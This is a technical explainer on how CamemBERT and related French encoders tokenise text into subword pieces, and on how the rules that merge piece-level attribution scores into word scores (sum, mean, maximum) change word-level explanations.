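# Subword tokenisation and word-level explanations in CamemBERT and other French BERT-style models

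## Tokens, words and explanations

CamemBERT is a neural language model for French that researchers at Facebook AI Research, Inria (France's national institute for computer science) and Sorbonne Université trained on web text and released in 2019. People use it to label text rather than write it. The *CamemBERT* documentation from Hugging Face, which distributes the model, lists sentiment analysis, recognising names and judging whether one sentence follows from another among its common uses. Explanations of why the model put a text in one class rather than another usually show the words that weighed most in the decision. The model's input, however, is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To rank words, a person or a program usually combines the token scores afterwards, and the method of combining them can change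 the ranking.

No published study seems to have changed only CamemBERT's tokeniser (the program that splits text into pieces), or only the formula that turns piece scores into word scores, and measured the effect on the explanation. Much of the argument therefore relies on inspecting the tokeniser and the software, on mathematics, and on experiments with other models.

### The encoder and its training

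CamemBERT descends from BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). Both models are encoders. They assign each piece of the input a vector, or list of numbers, and recompute it through a stack of layers so that it comes to depend on the pieces to its left and right. The standard CamemBERT has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

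Training has two stages. The first, pre-training, uses a large amount of unlabelled text with parts hidden. Martin, Muller and colleagues (2019), in *CamemBERT*, selected about 15 per cent of the pieces in each passage; they replaced 80 per cent of these with a blank marker and 10 per cent with random pieces, and left the remaining 10 per cent unchanged. The model then predicted the originals, and the training procedure adjusted the parameters whenever the model gave them too little probability. Pre-training teaches the model which words fit a French sentence, and it learns facts, such as which milk Camembert is made from, only as a by-product. Hugging Face's *CamemBERT* model card gives the example "Le camembert est un fromage de …!" A version of the model trained on 4 GB of Wikipedia fills the gap with "chèvre" (goat) at a probability of 0.49, while the correct answer, "vache" (cow), comes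 fifth at 0.02.

At this stage, Martin and colleagues hid whole words, never a part of one, because a model that sees most of a word can predict the missing part from the rest. They counted any text between two spaces as one word, referred to here as a written word. By that rule "l'école" (the school) is one written word, but a grammarian would count two linguistic words, the article "l'" and the noun "école". Hiding whole words made the training task harder but raised accuracy only from 81.0 to 81.6 per cent on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and barely improved grammatical tagging, parsing or name recognition.

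In the second stage, fine-tuning, a user adds a small classification layer to the pre-trained model and continues training on labelled examples. A few thousand examples are typically enough, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). To classify a whole text, CamemBERT's classification layer computes a score for each class from only the final vector of a special marker at the start of the sequence, so each piece of the text can affect the scores only through that vector. Fine-tuning usually changes the parameters of the entire model, not just the new layer, so two classifiers built from the same CamemBERT can depend on quite different words.

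### CamemBERT and the French encoders after it

CamemBERT, released in 2019, follows the design of RoBERTa, a version of BERT with better training. It differs mainly in hiding whole words during training and using SentencePiece, a tokeniser that learns its pieces from raw text. Martin and colleagues trained it on 138 GB of French web pages for a day, using 256 graphics processors. It scored 82.5 per cent on the French part of XNLI, against 76.9 for Google's multilingual BERT. A version trained on 4 GB of the same web text did about as well on most tasks, which suggested that other groups could train such models too.

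FlauBERT, from another French team, appeared a month after CamemBERT. In 2024 Inria researchers released two successors to CamemBERT. CamemBERTv2 keeps the RoBERTa design, while CamemBERTaV2 uses a newer one, DeBERTaV3, which handles the content of a piece and its position separately. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, added ModernCamemBERT, which accepts 8,192 pieces at a time where the original CamemBERT stops at 512. Because they trained one version on the same data as CamemBERTaV2, the comparison isolates the effect of the design fairly well. ModernCamemBERT was much faster to train, but CamemBERTaV2 scored higher on every task, including XNLI (84.8 against 83.3 per cent). On Hugging Face's *moderncamembert base* page, the model's makers recommend ModernCamemBERT for long inputs or fast processing and CamemBERTaV2 for other uses.

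In *Pantagruel*, Le, Pelloin and colleagues (2026) released encoders for French text and speech that learn partly by predicting the vectors of hidden passages. In *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026) trained French versions of ModernBERT, the design behind ModernCamemBERT, and report cutting the training text by up to 94 per cent without loss of performance. For medicine, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) built ModernCamemBERT-bio, described in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*. Its smaller version averages 61.6 on eight French biomedical tasks, compared with 36.5 for the original CamemBERT. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute CamemBERT's low average to its 512-piece limit, since clinical documents are long. However, CamemBERT scores slightly higher than that smaller version on the two tasks that consist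 of marking medical terms in a text.

The original CamemBERT remains in use for ordinary texts. *FrenchNews-7* (August 2026), a benchmark on assigning news articles to editorial desks, found that CamemBERT and CamemBERTaV2 both scored 0.847 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, and still recommends the older model for deployment. Questions about CamemBERT's explanations are therefore of practical interest. The answers may not transfer to its successors, because the tokenisers differ. The 2024 models use a revised tokeniser, which ModernCamemBERT shares with CamemBERTaV2. Le and colleagues trained their own, with 50,000 pieces to CamemBERT's 32,000.

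### Why models use pieces

Each entry in a model's vocabulary needs its own vector, which adds parameters. A vocabulary of all French word forms, including conjugations and plurals, would be enormous and would still lack new surnames and drug names. A vocabulary of single letters would cover every word but make sequences very long. Subword tokenisation is a compromise that keeps frequent words whole and builds rare ones from smaller pieces.

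*Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), a study of very small English models, notes that subword pieces can represent words outside a fixed vocabulary, and that a vocabulary of 8,192 pieces with vectors of 384 numbers already takes about 3.15 million parameters. CamemBERT has 32,000 pieces with vectors of 768 numbers, which comes to about 24.6 million parameters, more than a fifth of the model. Martin and colleagues name vocabulary size as the main reason CamemBERT is smaller than multilingual alternatives such as XLM-R, which uses 250,000 pieces to cover 100 languages.

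The drawback is that rare words are split into many pieces. *TransBERT* (2026), which presents a French encoder for the life sciences, gives the example of "infarctus du myocarde," (heart attack, followed by a comma). CamemBERT's tokeniser splits "infarctus" into "inf", "arc", "tu" and "s", and needs nine pieces for the whole phrase, while a tokeniser made for the field needs four. Two of the fragments look like unrelated French words, "arc" (bow) and "tu" (you), so a display that coloured each fragment separately would confuse a cardiologist.

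### What an attribution method returns

An attribution method takes a model, one text and one class, and gives each piece of the text a score for its contribution to that prediction. For the phrase above, it returns nine scores. They apply only to that text and that class, so they do not show how the model treats heart attacks in general.

Attention scores take the least computation to obtain. Each layer of an encoder computes a piece's new vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the pieces, and attention scores are the weights. Some analysts treat them as measures of importance, but a large weight shows only that a layer drew heavily on a piece, and the prediction may not have depended on it. Gradient times input uses derivatives, which measure how fast the class score would change if the numbers in a piece's vector moved slightly. It multiplies each derivative by the corresponding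 number and adds up the results. Integrated gradients averages such derivatives along a straight line from a neutral input, such as a row of blanks, to the real text; its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the prediction score and passes it back through the network. Each layer divides its share among the values that fed into it, until the score reaches the input pieces.

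Other methods alter the text instead of looking inside the model. Occlusion deletes or masks one piece at a time and records how much the prediction changes. LIME runs the model on many copies of the text with random parts missing and fits a simple linear formula to the results; the coefficients are the scores. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, average the change in the prediction when a piece is added to each possible subset of the others. The number of subsets doubles with every extra piece, so programs estimate the average from a sample. All three methods can score whole words as easily as pieces, but someone must then decide what counts as a word before the scoring.

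These methods can disagree about the same prediction, and researchers judge them by two standards. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. If a classifier files a hospital letter under cardiology, an explanation that highlights "infarctus" will seem plausible to most doctors, but it is unfaithful if the classifier actually relied on the department's letterhead. Researchers cannot read the true reasons from the model's 110 million parameters, so they test faithfulness indirectly, commonly by deleting the parts of the text with the highest scores and checking whether the prediction changes. To measure plausibility, they can compare the scores with the words that people mark as important.

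### From piece scores to word scores

A word-level explanation of CamemBERT normally takes three steps. The tokeniser splits the text into pieces, an attribution method scores each piece, and a merging rule combines the scores of each word's pieces into one. The model's developers fixed the tokeniser before pre-training. The analyst chooses the attribution method, and may either choose the merging rule, such as a sum, mean or maximum, or use the software's default.

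The rule for combining piece scores into a word score can change which word ranks first, even when the model, the text and the piece scores stay the same. In an invented example, the four pieces of "infarctus" score 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, and another word, which the tokeniser left whole, scores 0.30. If the piece scores are summed, "infarctus" gets 0.60 and ranks first. It ranks second if the word score is the mean (0.15) or the maximum (0.20).

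Word scores built by summing piece scores can be unfaithful even when the piece scores are faithful. Under occlusion, for example, masking "tu" alone may hardly change the prediction, because the other three fragments still identify the word. This assumption is reasonable, since Martin and colleagues hid whole words in pre-training for much the same reason, but it is inferred from how the model learns, not measured on a classifier. Masking any other single fragment might have equally little effect. The four small scores would then correctly describe the effect of masking each fragment alone, and their sum would also be small, yet masking the whole word could overturn the prediction. Conversely, poor piece scores can produce a sound word score if a method overrates one fragment and underrates its neighbour by the same amount, because the errors cancel in the sum.

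A deletion test must remove the same kind of unit that its claim is about. Removing subword pieces in order of their scores tests the piece scores, so testing a ranking of words requires removing whole words. In French, the experimenter must also decide what counts as a word. Removing the written word "l'école" takes out the article along with the noun, while removing the linguistic word "école" leaves a stranded "l'" that no French sentence would contain.

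## How CamemBERT splits French text

CamemBERT's tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed list of character strings, which the program SentencePiece built from French web pages. It uses no dictionary or rules of French grammar. Many pieces still match linguistic words, because short common words are also frequent strings. Others are fragments of words, and a few contain more than one linguistic word.

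### How SentencePiece learns and applies a vocabulary

Older tokenisers usually begin by cutting a text at spaces and punctuation marks, using rules written for one language. SentencePiece skips this step and treats the space as an ordinary character. It replaces each space with the sign ▁ and attaches it to the front of the next piece, so the sign marks pieces that came after a space in the original text. Joining the pieces and turning each ▁ back into a space restores the text. According to Hugging Face's documentation for CamemBERT, the tokeniser also adds a space before the first word by default, so that a word looks the same at the start of a text as in the middle.

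SentencePiece learned CamemBERT's list of pieces with Unigram, one of its two algorithms. Unigram begins with a very large set of candidate strings from sample text and estimates a probability for each. It then calculates how much less probable the sample would become without each candidate, and discards the candidates whose removal would lower that probability least. It repeats these two steps until the list reaches the chosen size. It never discards single characters, so the tokeniser can still spell out an unusual word. Settings vary between tokenisers. NIRVLab's *Unigram Tokenizer for French XNLI*, a small separate project, kept three quarters of the candidates in each round and allowed no piece longer than 16 characters. For CamemBERT, Martin and colleagues drew 10 million sentences at random from the pre-training text and set the list size at 32,000 pieces. The size of 30,522 in Hugging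 Face's documentation is a default setting carried over from English BERT.

The tokeniser looks for the most probable way to split a new text. Unigram treats the pieces as independent, so the probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* illustrates this with a toy vocabulary whose counts add up to 210, including 15 for "hug", 15 for "h", 20 for "ug", 36 for "u" and 20 for "g". The whole word "hug" has a probability of 15/210, or about 0.071. Splitting it into "h" and "ug" gives (15/210) × (20/210), or about 0.0068, and splitting it into three letters gives about 0.0012. Each extra piece multiplies the probability by another small fraction, so the method favours a few frequent pieces over many. The tokeniser therefore separates a stem from its ending only if the two strings happen to be frequent enough.

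Some models are trained with splits that vary at random, so the same word can be cut in several ways. Martin and colleagues left this option out of CamemBERT for simplicity, so it learned from one fixed split of each text. CamemBERT always splits a given written word into the same pieces, whatever sentence surrounds it.

### Unigram or byte-pair encoding

CamemBERT's vocabulary file is named "sentencepiece.bpe.model", which suggests byte-pair encoding (BPE) rather than Unigram. BPE works in the opposite direction from Unigram. It starts from single characters, joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new piece, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. To split a new text, it applies the same joins in the same order. The two algorithms can split the same word differently, so anyone who rebuilds CamemBERT's tokeniser or compares it with another needs to know which one it uses.

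Martin and colleagues' paper calls SentencePiece an extension of BPE and a related method, WordPiece, which does not settle whether CamemBERT's tokeniser uses BPE or Unigram. Hugging Face's documentation describes the tokeniser as based on Unigram. The file name suggests BPE, but this is weak evidence, since XLM-R has a file of the same name and its developers state that they used Unigram.

The numbering of the pieces also points to Unigram. A test of CamemBERT's tokeniser in Hugging Face's Transformers library lists the expected piece numbers for two French sentences, and their order shows which number belongs to which piece. "▁de" is number 8 and "▁d" is number 18. BPE lists pieces in the order it joins them, and it must join two of the three characters in "▁de" before it can make the whole piece. No such pair can come before number 8, because number 7 is the comma and the lower numbers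 belong to special markers. Unigram lists pieces from most to least probable, which fits a list that opens with the comma, "▁de", the full stop, the letter "s" and the apostrophe. This argument assumes that nobody reordered the list afterwards, but together with the documentation it makes Unigram close to certain.

### One sentence and three word counts

The standard example for CamemBERT is "J'aime le camembert !" (I like Camembert!), with the usual French space before the exclamation mark. The model card by Martin and colleagues lists eight pieces: ▁J, ', aime, ▁le, ▁ca, member, t and ▁!. The tokeniser then adds a marker at each end, so the model receives ten vectors.

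The verb "aime" is kept whole but has no ▁, because it follows an apostrophe and not a space. The piece "member" also lacks ▁, but only "aime" begins a linguistic word, so a missing ▁ can't be used to tell whether a piece begins one. A program that starts a new word at every ▁ will treat "J'aime" as one word. It will do the same with "n'aime" in "je n'aime pas" (I do not like), where the function word "n'" carries part of the negation.

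The number of words in the sentence depends on the counting rule. The table counts them by spaces, by grammar and by unbroken runs of letters. The grammatical count follows *Tokenization*, the French guidelines from Universal Dependencies, an international project for annotating sentences. These guidelines keep an apostrophe with the word before it and count punctuation marks as separate units.

| Rule | Units | Number | Pieces per unit | Units in two or more pieces |
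|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces | J'aime / le / camembert / ! | 4 | 2.0 | 2 of 4 |
| Grammar | J' / aime / le / camembert / ! | 5 | 1.6 | 2 of 5 |
| Letters only | J / aime / le / camembert | 4 | 1.5 | 1 of 4 |

Splitting "J'aime le camembert !" at spaces gives four words, and so does counting each unbroken run of letters, but the words differ. Splitting at spaces keeps "J'aime" together and treats the exclamation mark as a word. Counting runs of letters separates "J" from "aime" and leaves the apostrophe and exclamation mark outside any word, so their scores don't count towards any word either. If the writer omits the space before the exclamation mark, as many people do online, splitting at spaces gives only three words, the last of which is "camembert!".

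Because ▁ is part of the piece, the same letters with and without it are separate vocabulary entries with separate vectors. TeDataPro, a user of a question-and-answer site, found that CamemBERT's vocabulary contains "▁sirop" (syrup) but not "sirop". The word usually follows a space and is kept as one piece, but in "(sirop)" it follows a bracket, so the tokeniser has to build it from smaller pieces. Words that begin with a vowel follow an apostrophe much more often, which probably explains why the vocabulary contains "aime" without ▁. A frequent verb of this kind may well have two entries, one for "il aime" and another for "j'aime".

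CamemBERT's six published versions do not all use the same list of pieces. In another copy of the model card, Martin and colleagues load the version trained on Wikipedia, which divides the example into the same eight pieces but numbers them differently. "aime" is 660 in the standard version and 10,600 in the Wikipedia one, while the exclamation mark is 83 in the standard version and 1,114 in the Wikipedia one. Encyclopaedia articles seldom say that someone likes something, which may explain the higher number for "aime". Other words may split differently between versions, so an analyst should load the tokeniser that belongs to the model under study.

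### Elision, contraction and hyphens

Elision shortens a function word before a vowel and joins it to the next word with an apostrophe. In the model card's example, CamemBERT splits the elided pronoun into two pieces, ▁J and the apostrophe, and keeps the verb as a third. Hugging Face's test shows the same pattern for "d'apprentissage" (of learning) and "l'instar" (in the phrase "à l'instar de", like). Each becomes three pieces, and the middle one is number 11, the apostrophe's number in the model card. The tokeniser therefore separates the function word from the noun, but also from its own apostrophe, so anyone who wants a score for the article "l'" has to combine two pieces.

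With contractions, a single piece can cover two words. French merges "de" and "le" (of the) into "du", and "à" and "les" (to the) into "aux". Universal Dependencies treats each of these contractions as two words. In Hugging Face's test, CamemBERT gives "du" a single piece, so an attribution method can return only one score for the preposition and article together. "Des" appears four times in the two test sentences, always as piece number 20. It stands for "de" plus "les" in "traitement automatique des langues" (automatic processing of languages), but is the plural article in "gérer des données" (to handle data). Because both uses have the same single piece, no rule for merging pieces can distinguish them, and a grammatical count needs a parser. There seems to be no published output for "au" or "aux", but both are so common that each is probably a single piece.

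"Aujourd'hui" (today) contains an apostrophe but is one word in modern French, and Universal Dependencies leaves it whole. A program that counts runs of letters finds two words, "aujourd" and "hui", which French speakers don't use on their own. CamemBERT's tokeniser separates the apostrophe in "J'aime". If it does the same here, the word has at least three pieces, but this is a guess that no published output seems to confirm.

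In French questions, a hyphen can join a verb to the pronoun that follows it. Universal Dependencies divides "vient-il" (is he coming) into "vient" and "-il", and "donne-t-il" (does he give) into "donne" and "-t-il", where the "t" only eases pronunciation. Splitting at spaces would leave "donne-t-il" as one word, while counting each unbroken run of letters as a word would give three, including a bare "t". Rules for hyphens also need exceptions, because Universal Dependencies keeps "sous-marin" (submarine) and "États-Unis" (United States) whole, although their hyphens look the same as the one in "vient-il". CamemBERT's own split of "donne-t-il" is unconfirmed.

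Published tools draw these boundaries using sometimes detailed rules. The tokeniser *quelquhui*, written by the developer thjbdvlt for contemporary French, splits "j'arrive" (I arrive) and "peut-on" (can one) but keeps "aujourd'hui" (today) and the colloquial "r'garder" (to look) whole. CamemBERT's tokeniser has no such rules, so an analyst who wants linguistic words must run a second program on the text and then match its words to CamemBERT's pieces by position.

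The apostrophe comes in two forms: the straight one (') that keyboards normally produce, and the curly one (’) that word processors and newspapers often print. Computers treat them as different characters, and standard Unicode normalisation, the clean-up that many tokenisers apply first, does not convert one into the other. The straight apostrophe is one of the most frequent pieces in CamemBERT's list, but no published source confirms how the tokeniser treats the curly one. If the list contains it, "J’aime" may split in the same places as "J'aime", but the model will receive a different vector for the apostrophe. If the list does not contain it, the tokeniser will insert its marker for unknown characters. Either way, two copies of a text that look the same to a reader could produce different explanations.

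### Rare words and inclusive spellings

The tokeniser does not always split rare words where a linguist would. In *Issue with CamemBERT tokenizer*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a contributor reports that it splits "anticonstitutionnellement" (unconstitutionally) into ▁anti, c, onstitutionnelle and ment. This correctly separates the prefix "anti" and the adverb ending "ment", but it also splits the stem "constitutionnelle" after its first letter.

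Ordinary technical prose has the same problem on a smaller scale. In Hugging Face's test, the tokeniser splits "séquentielles" (sequential) into four pieces and "récurrents" (recurrent) into two. "Transformeur" and its plural "transformeurs" share a first piece and differ in the second. TAL, the French abbreviation for natural language processing, is one piece, while RNN (recurrent neural network) is split into three single letters. A piece can also include punctuation. "2017," with its comma appears to be one piece, as does the closing bracket with the full stop after it. A score for the year 2017 therefore includes the comma, and no later step can separate them.

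Inclusive spellings combine masculine and feminine forms, as in "étudiant·e·s" for students of any gender. Writers use many variants. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025), a study of gender bias in language models, records "auteur·ice", "auteur(ice)" and "auteurICE" (author). The dot also varies, because Unicode has several characters that look nearly alike, such as the middle dot and the hyphenation point. Splitting at spaces keeps "étudiant·e·s" as one word, while splitting at every character that isn't a letter gives "étudiant", "e" and "s", which makes the feminine ending a separate word. Thjbdvlt's tokeniser keeps similar forms whole, for example "relecteur.rice.s" (proofreaders).

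There seems to be no published example of how CamemBERT splits the inclusive form "étudiant·e·s". Since the model's vocabulary dates from 2019 and holds only 32,000 pieces, the tokeniser probably cuts the form at the dots, and it may replace a rarer kind of dot with the marker for unknown characters. *Impact of French Inclusive Language on NLP Tools* (2022) reports that the error rates of two grammatical taggers, TreeTagger and spaCy, rose by 3 to 7 percentage points on inclusive passages. These results do not cover CamemBERT or its explanations.

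The table below lists the main cases. The last column shows the pieces where the source prints them, and otherwise the number of pieces.

| Form | By spaces | By grammar | By letters | CamemBERT's pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J'aime | 1 | 2 | 2 | ▁J, ', aime |
| d'apprentissage | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| du | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| aujourd'hui | 1 | 1 | 2 | unconfirmed |
| donne-t-il | 1 | 2 | 3 | unconfirmed |
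| séquentielles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| anticonstitutionnellement | 1 | 1 | 1 | ▁anti, c, onstitutionnelle, ment |
| étudiant·e·s | 1 | usually 1 | 3 | unconfirmed |

### Fertility and split ratio

Two measures describe how finely a tokeniser cuts a text. Fertility is the average number of pieces per word, and a value of 1 means that every word stays whole. The split ratio is the share of words that the tokeniser cuts into two or more pieces. Two tokenisers can have the same fertility but different split ratios if one cuts a few rare words into many pieces and the other cuts many words in two. For word-level explanations, the split ratio is also the share of words that need a merging rule.

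Both measures depend on what counts as a word. The two sentences in Hugging Face's test contain 55 written words and 74 pieces, which gives a fertility of 1.35. Ten of the written words have two or more pieces, a split ratio of 18 per cent, but in five of those ten the tokeniser has only detached an apostrophe, a bracket, a comma or a full stop. Counting each run of letters or digits as a word gives 57 words and leaves out nine pieces that are only punctuation, which lowers fertility to 1.14 and the split ratio to 9 per cent. Two sentences about neural networks are far too few to estimate CamemBERT's fertility for French in general, but they show how much the counting rule can change a published figure.

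NIRVLab reports a fertility of 1.47 for its own tokeniser, which resembles CamemBERT's in using Unigram and 32,000 pieces. It learned from about 800,000 sentences of the French XNLI data, a much smaller and narrower sample than CamemBERT's. In medical text the figures range from 1.38 to 2.30, depending on the tokeniser's training data and algorithm. These come from the most thorough French study of tokenisation, by Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024), in *How Important Is Tokenization in French Medical Masked Language Models?*

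### Morphemes and French medical terms

A morpheme is the smallest unit of meaning in a word. "Ophtalmoscope", an instrument for examining the eye, has two, "ophtalmo" and "scope". Doctors use such parts to work out unfamiliar terms, and it seems reasonable to expect that a model would also benefit from splitting words there. Labrak and colleagues tested this by building 16 tokenisers of 32,000 pieces each, half with BPE and half with SentencePiece. They trained each on one gigabyte of text from one of four sources: NACHOS (French medical text), PubMed Central (English medical articles), CC100 (general web text) or French Wikipedia. They built two versions of each combination, a plain one and one with about 600 medical morphemes that the tokeniser had to use wherever they occurred.

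The team then trained a new model of the same general type as CamemBERT from scratch for each tokeniser, using the same 7.4 GB of French medical text and 20 hours of training each time. They fine-tuned every model on 23 tasks and averaged four runs per task. This was a controlled experiment on French, since the tokeniser was the only planned difference between the models, but each tokeniser had only one pre-training run.

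They also compared the splits of 150 medical terms with the official morpheme divisions from the Académie française, which rules on French usage. The table gives the SentencePiece results, first for the plain version and then for the version with added morphemes.

| Training text | Pieces per word | Terms split exactly at morphemes |
|---|---|---|
| NACHOS | 1.38 / 1.51 | 56.6% / 61.3% |
| CC100 | 1.52 / 1.60 | 24.0% / 36.6% |
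| French Wikipedia | 1.55 / 1.62 | 18.0% / 34.0% |
| PubMed Central | 2.26 / 2.24 | 14.6% / 32.0% |

CamemBERT's tokeniser was not among the 16. The CC100 version is probably the most similar, since it also used SentencePiece and general web text, and it matched the official division for only about a quarter of the terms. BPE produced almost the same number of pieces as SentencePiece but placed the boundaries less accurately, matching 21.3 per cent of the terms with NACHOS. Some of its misses were small, such as cutting "ophtalmoscope" into "ophtalm" and "oscope", one letter away from the right place. The BPE tokeniser trained on Wikipedia gave "oph", "tal", "mos" and "cope".

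Better boundaries did not reliably produce better models. Adding morphemes raised the score on about a quarter of the tasks, and the best results came mostly from plain tokenisers trained on NACHOS. Even very fine splitting lowered scores only modestly. With BPE, the tokeniser trained on English articles produced 2.30 pieces per word, against 1.54 for the one trained on general web text. The resulting models averaged 62.6 and 64.6 respectively on tasks that involve marking medical terms and similar expressions.

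Across the tasks, Labrak and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.48 between the number of pieces per word and the score, so fewer pieces tended to go with better scores. This is weaker evidence of a causal effect than it appears, because the four tokenisers trained on English text account for nearly all the variation in piece counts. The other twelve produce between 1.38 and 1.62 pieces per word. The correlation may therefore reflect a vocabulary made for the wrong language as much as the number of pieces. Labrak and colleagues also describe the correlation for classification as close to zero, but their figures for the six classification tasks range from −0.02 to −0.82 and average about −0.37.

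Another of their experiments may help explain why awkward splits did so little harm. They froze parts of a model so that fine-tuning could not change them. When the task was classifying spoken drug prescriptions, freezing the vectors of the pieces lowered the score only from 94.8 to 94.7, while freezing the layers above them lowered it to 84.8. Most of the adaptation therefore happened in those layers, which fits the team's view that the encoder can compensate for poor pieces.

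Labrak and colleagues measured task performance but computed no explanations, so their experiment does not show whether a tokeniser that hardly affects accuracy also has little effect on the explanation. The effect could be large, because a model may classify a text correctly from "oph", "tal", "mos" and "cope" while an attribution method still returns a separate score for each of the four pieces.

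### How other French models split text

CamemBERTv2 and CamemBERTaV2, the 2024 successors, replace the SentencePiece tokeniser with a WordPiece tokeniser that has a vocabulary of 32,768 pieces. WordPiece works through a word from left to right, each time taking the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches. The new vocabulary includes emoji, the tab and the line break, and the tokeniser cuts numbers into pieces of at most two digits, so "2017" becomes "20" and "17". WordPiece puts two hash signs before a piece that continues a word, whereas the old tokeniser put ▁ before a piece that begins one, so a program that looks for ▁ will fail on these models. No published split of "J'aime le camembert !" by the new tokeniser seems to exist.

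FlauBERT's tokeniser first runs Moses, a program that uses rules for French to divide the text into words and punctuation marks. BPE then splits the rarer words. Moses keeps an apostrophe with the shortened word before it, so "J'aime" should reach BPE as "J'" and "aime", the same two words as in Universal Dependencies. An explanation of FlauBERT can therefore score the pronoun and the verb separately without a second program, if the software keeps Moses's word boundaries.

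CharacterBERT-French doesn't use subword pieces. A small network reads the letters of each word and computes one vector for the whole word, however rare it is. "Ophtalmoscope" and "anticonstitutionnellement" would each receive a single score, with no need for a rule to merge the scores of separate pieces. But a program still has to divide the text into words first, and the usual BERT rule separates every punctuation mark. "J'aime" would therefore become three units, "J", an apostrophe and "aime", as in CamemBERT.

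## How splitting a word changes its score

CamemBERT's tokeniser splits "camembert" into three pieces, so the word's score depends on the rule used to merge the piece scores. The split can also change the piece scores themselves, since many attribution methods divide a prediction among all the inputs, and splitting a word adds inputs.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They trace the differences between methods to five choices, including which reference input a method compares the text with and how it represents a missing feature. Their notation starts from a fixed list of input features, which for text is often determined by the tokeniser. The examples that follow keep the method fixed and vary the number of pieces a word is split into. The numbers in these examples are invented for illustration, except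 where a named study measured them.

### Sum, mean and maximum

Suppose a method gives the three pieces of "camembert" the scores 0.10, 0.30 and −0.10, where a negative score means the piece counted against the class. "Aime", which is one piece, scores 0.20.

| Merging rule | camembert | aime | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.20 | camembert |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.20 | camembert |
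| Mean | 0.10 | 0.20 | aime |
| First piece only | 0.10 | 0.20 | aime |
| Mean, ignoring minus signs | 0.17 | 0.20 | aime |

The main argument for the sum is completeness, which means that a method's scores for all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for the text, F(x), and its output for the reference input, F(x′). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes each score as a portion of the change in output, and portions can be added. If every other piece of the sentence in the example scores zero, the total change is 0.50. The summed word scores also come to 0.50, but the means come to only 0.30, which leaves 0.20 of the change unassigned to any word.

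There is also an argument for using the mean. Suppose each piece score contains an independent random error with the same spread and an average of zero. The error in a sum of k scores has a spread √k times as large, so a word in four pieces has twice the error of a whole word and is more likely to land at the top or bottom of a ranking by chance. With the mean, the four-piece word has half the error of a whole word, but the total real evidence from its pieces is also divided by four.

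Taking the maximum also introduces a bias, because a word with more pieces has more chances of a high score. If irrelevant pieces receive random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected maximum of k of them is k/(k+1), which is 0.5 for a whole word and 0.8 for a word in four pieces.

### Methods whose scores are never negative

When a word gains a piece, the sum of its piece scores changes by the new piece's score. The sum can rise or fall if scores are signed, but it cannot fall with methods that never return a negative score. Adding a weak piece also pulls the mean down towards that piece's score. For example, a word with one piece scored at 0.60 and three at 0.05 has a sum of 0.75 and a mean of about 0.19. An unsplit word with a score of 0.60 would rank below it by sum and far above it by mean, although the highest piece score is the same in both words.

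Attention scores and scores that measure only the size of a gradient are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counts for or against a prediction. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared seven ways of explaining one prediction of a sentiment classifier. All seven gave the word "questionable" a large weight, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive classification.

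The LRP variant by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, is less obvious, because ordinary LRP does produce negative scores. For each layer b, the variant takes the matrix of attention weights, A, and calculates how fast the class score would change with each weight, ∇A. It also uses LRP to assign each weight a relevance, R. It then computes:

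M(b) = I + average over heads of [∇A(b) ⊙ R(b)]⁺

C = M(1) · M(2) · … · M(B)

Heads are attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer. The sign ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two matrices, and the raised plus sign replaces every negative result with zero. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which represents the part of each vector that bypasses the attention step. The second line multiplies the matrices of all B layers, 12 in the standard CamemBERT. The classifier computes its answer from the special marker at the start of the text, so the piece scores are the entries in that marker's row of C.

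Every entry of every M(b) is zero or more, and matrix multiplication only multiplies and adds entries, so C cannot contain a negative number. As with other methods whose scores are never negative, summing over a word's pieces therefore tends to give higher scores to words split into many pieces, while averaging dilutes the effect of a high-scoring piece.

Its scores also lack a fixed total. Chefer and colleagues prove that passing relevance back through the matrix multiplication inside attention would double the total, and they rescale the relevances to prevent this. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) object in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the rescaling enforces conservation artificially. Even with the rescaling, the variant then multiplies by gradients, discards negative values and multiplies across layers, so the final row need not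 add up to the class score. The sum of a word's subword scores is therefore not a share of the class score.

How the variant responds to a split depends partly on attention weights, which must add up to 1. Suppose a word receives 0.1 of the attention and the rest of the text receives 0.9. A tokeniser then splits the word into three pieces, each of which receives as much attention, relative to the rest of the text, as the whole word did. Although the rest of the text stays the same, the sum for the three pieces rises to 3/(3 + 9), or 0.25, and their mean falls to about 0.083. In general, if a word's initial share is p, splitting it into k such pieces gives a total of kp/(1 + (k − 1)p). Chefer and colleagues' variant multiplies these weights by gradients and relevances that the split would also alter, so no comparable formula gives its final score.

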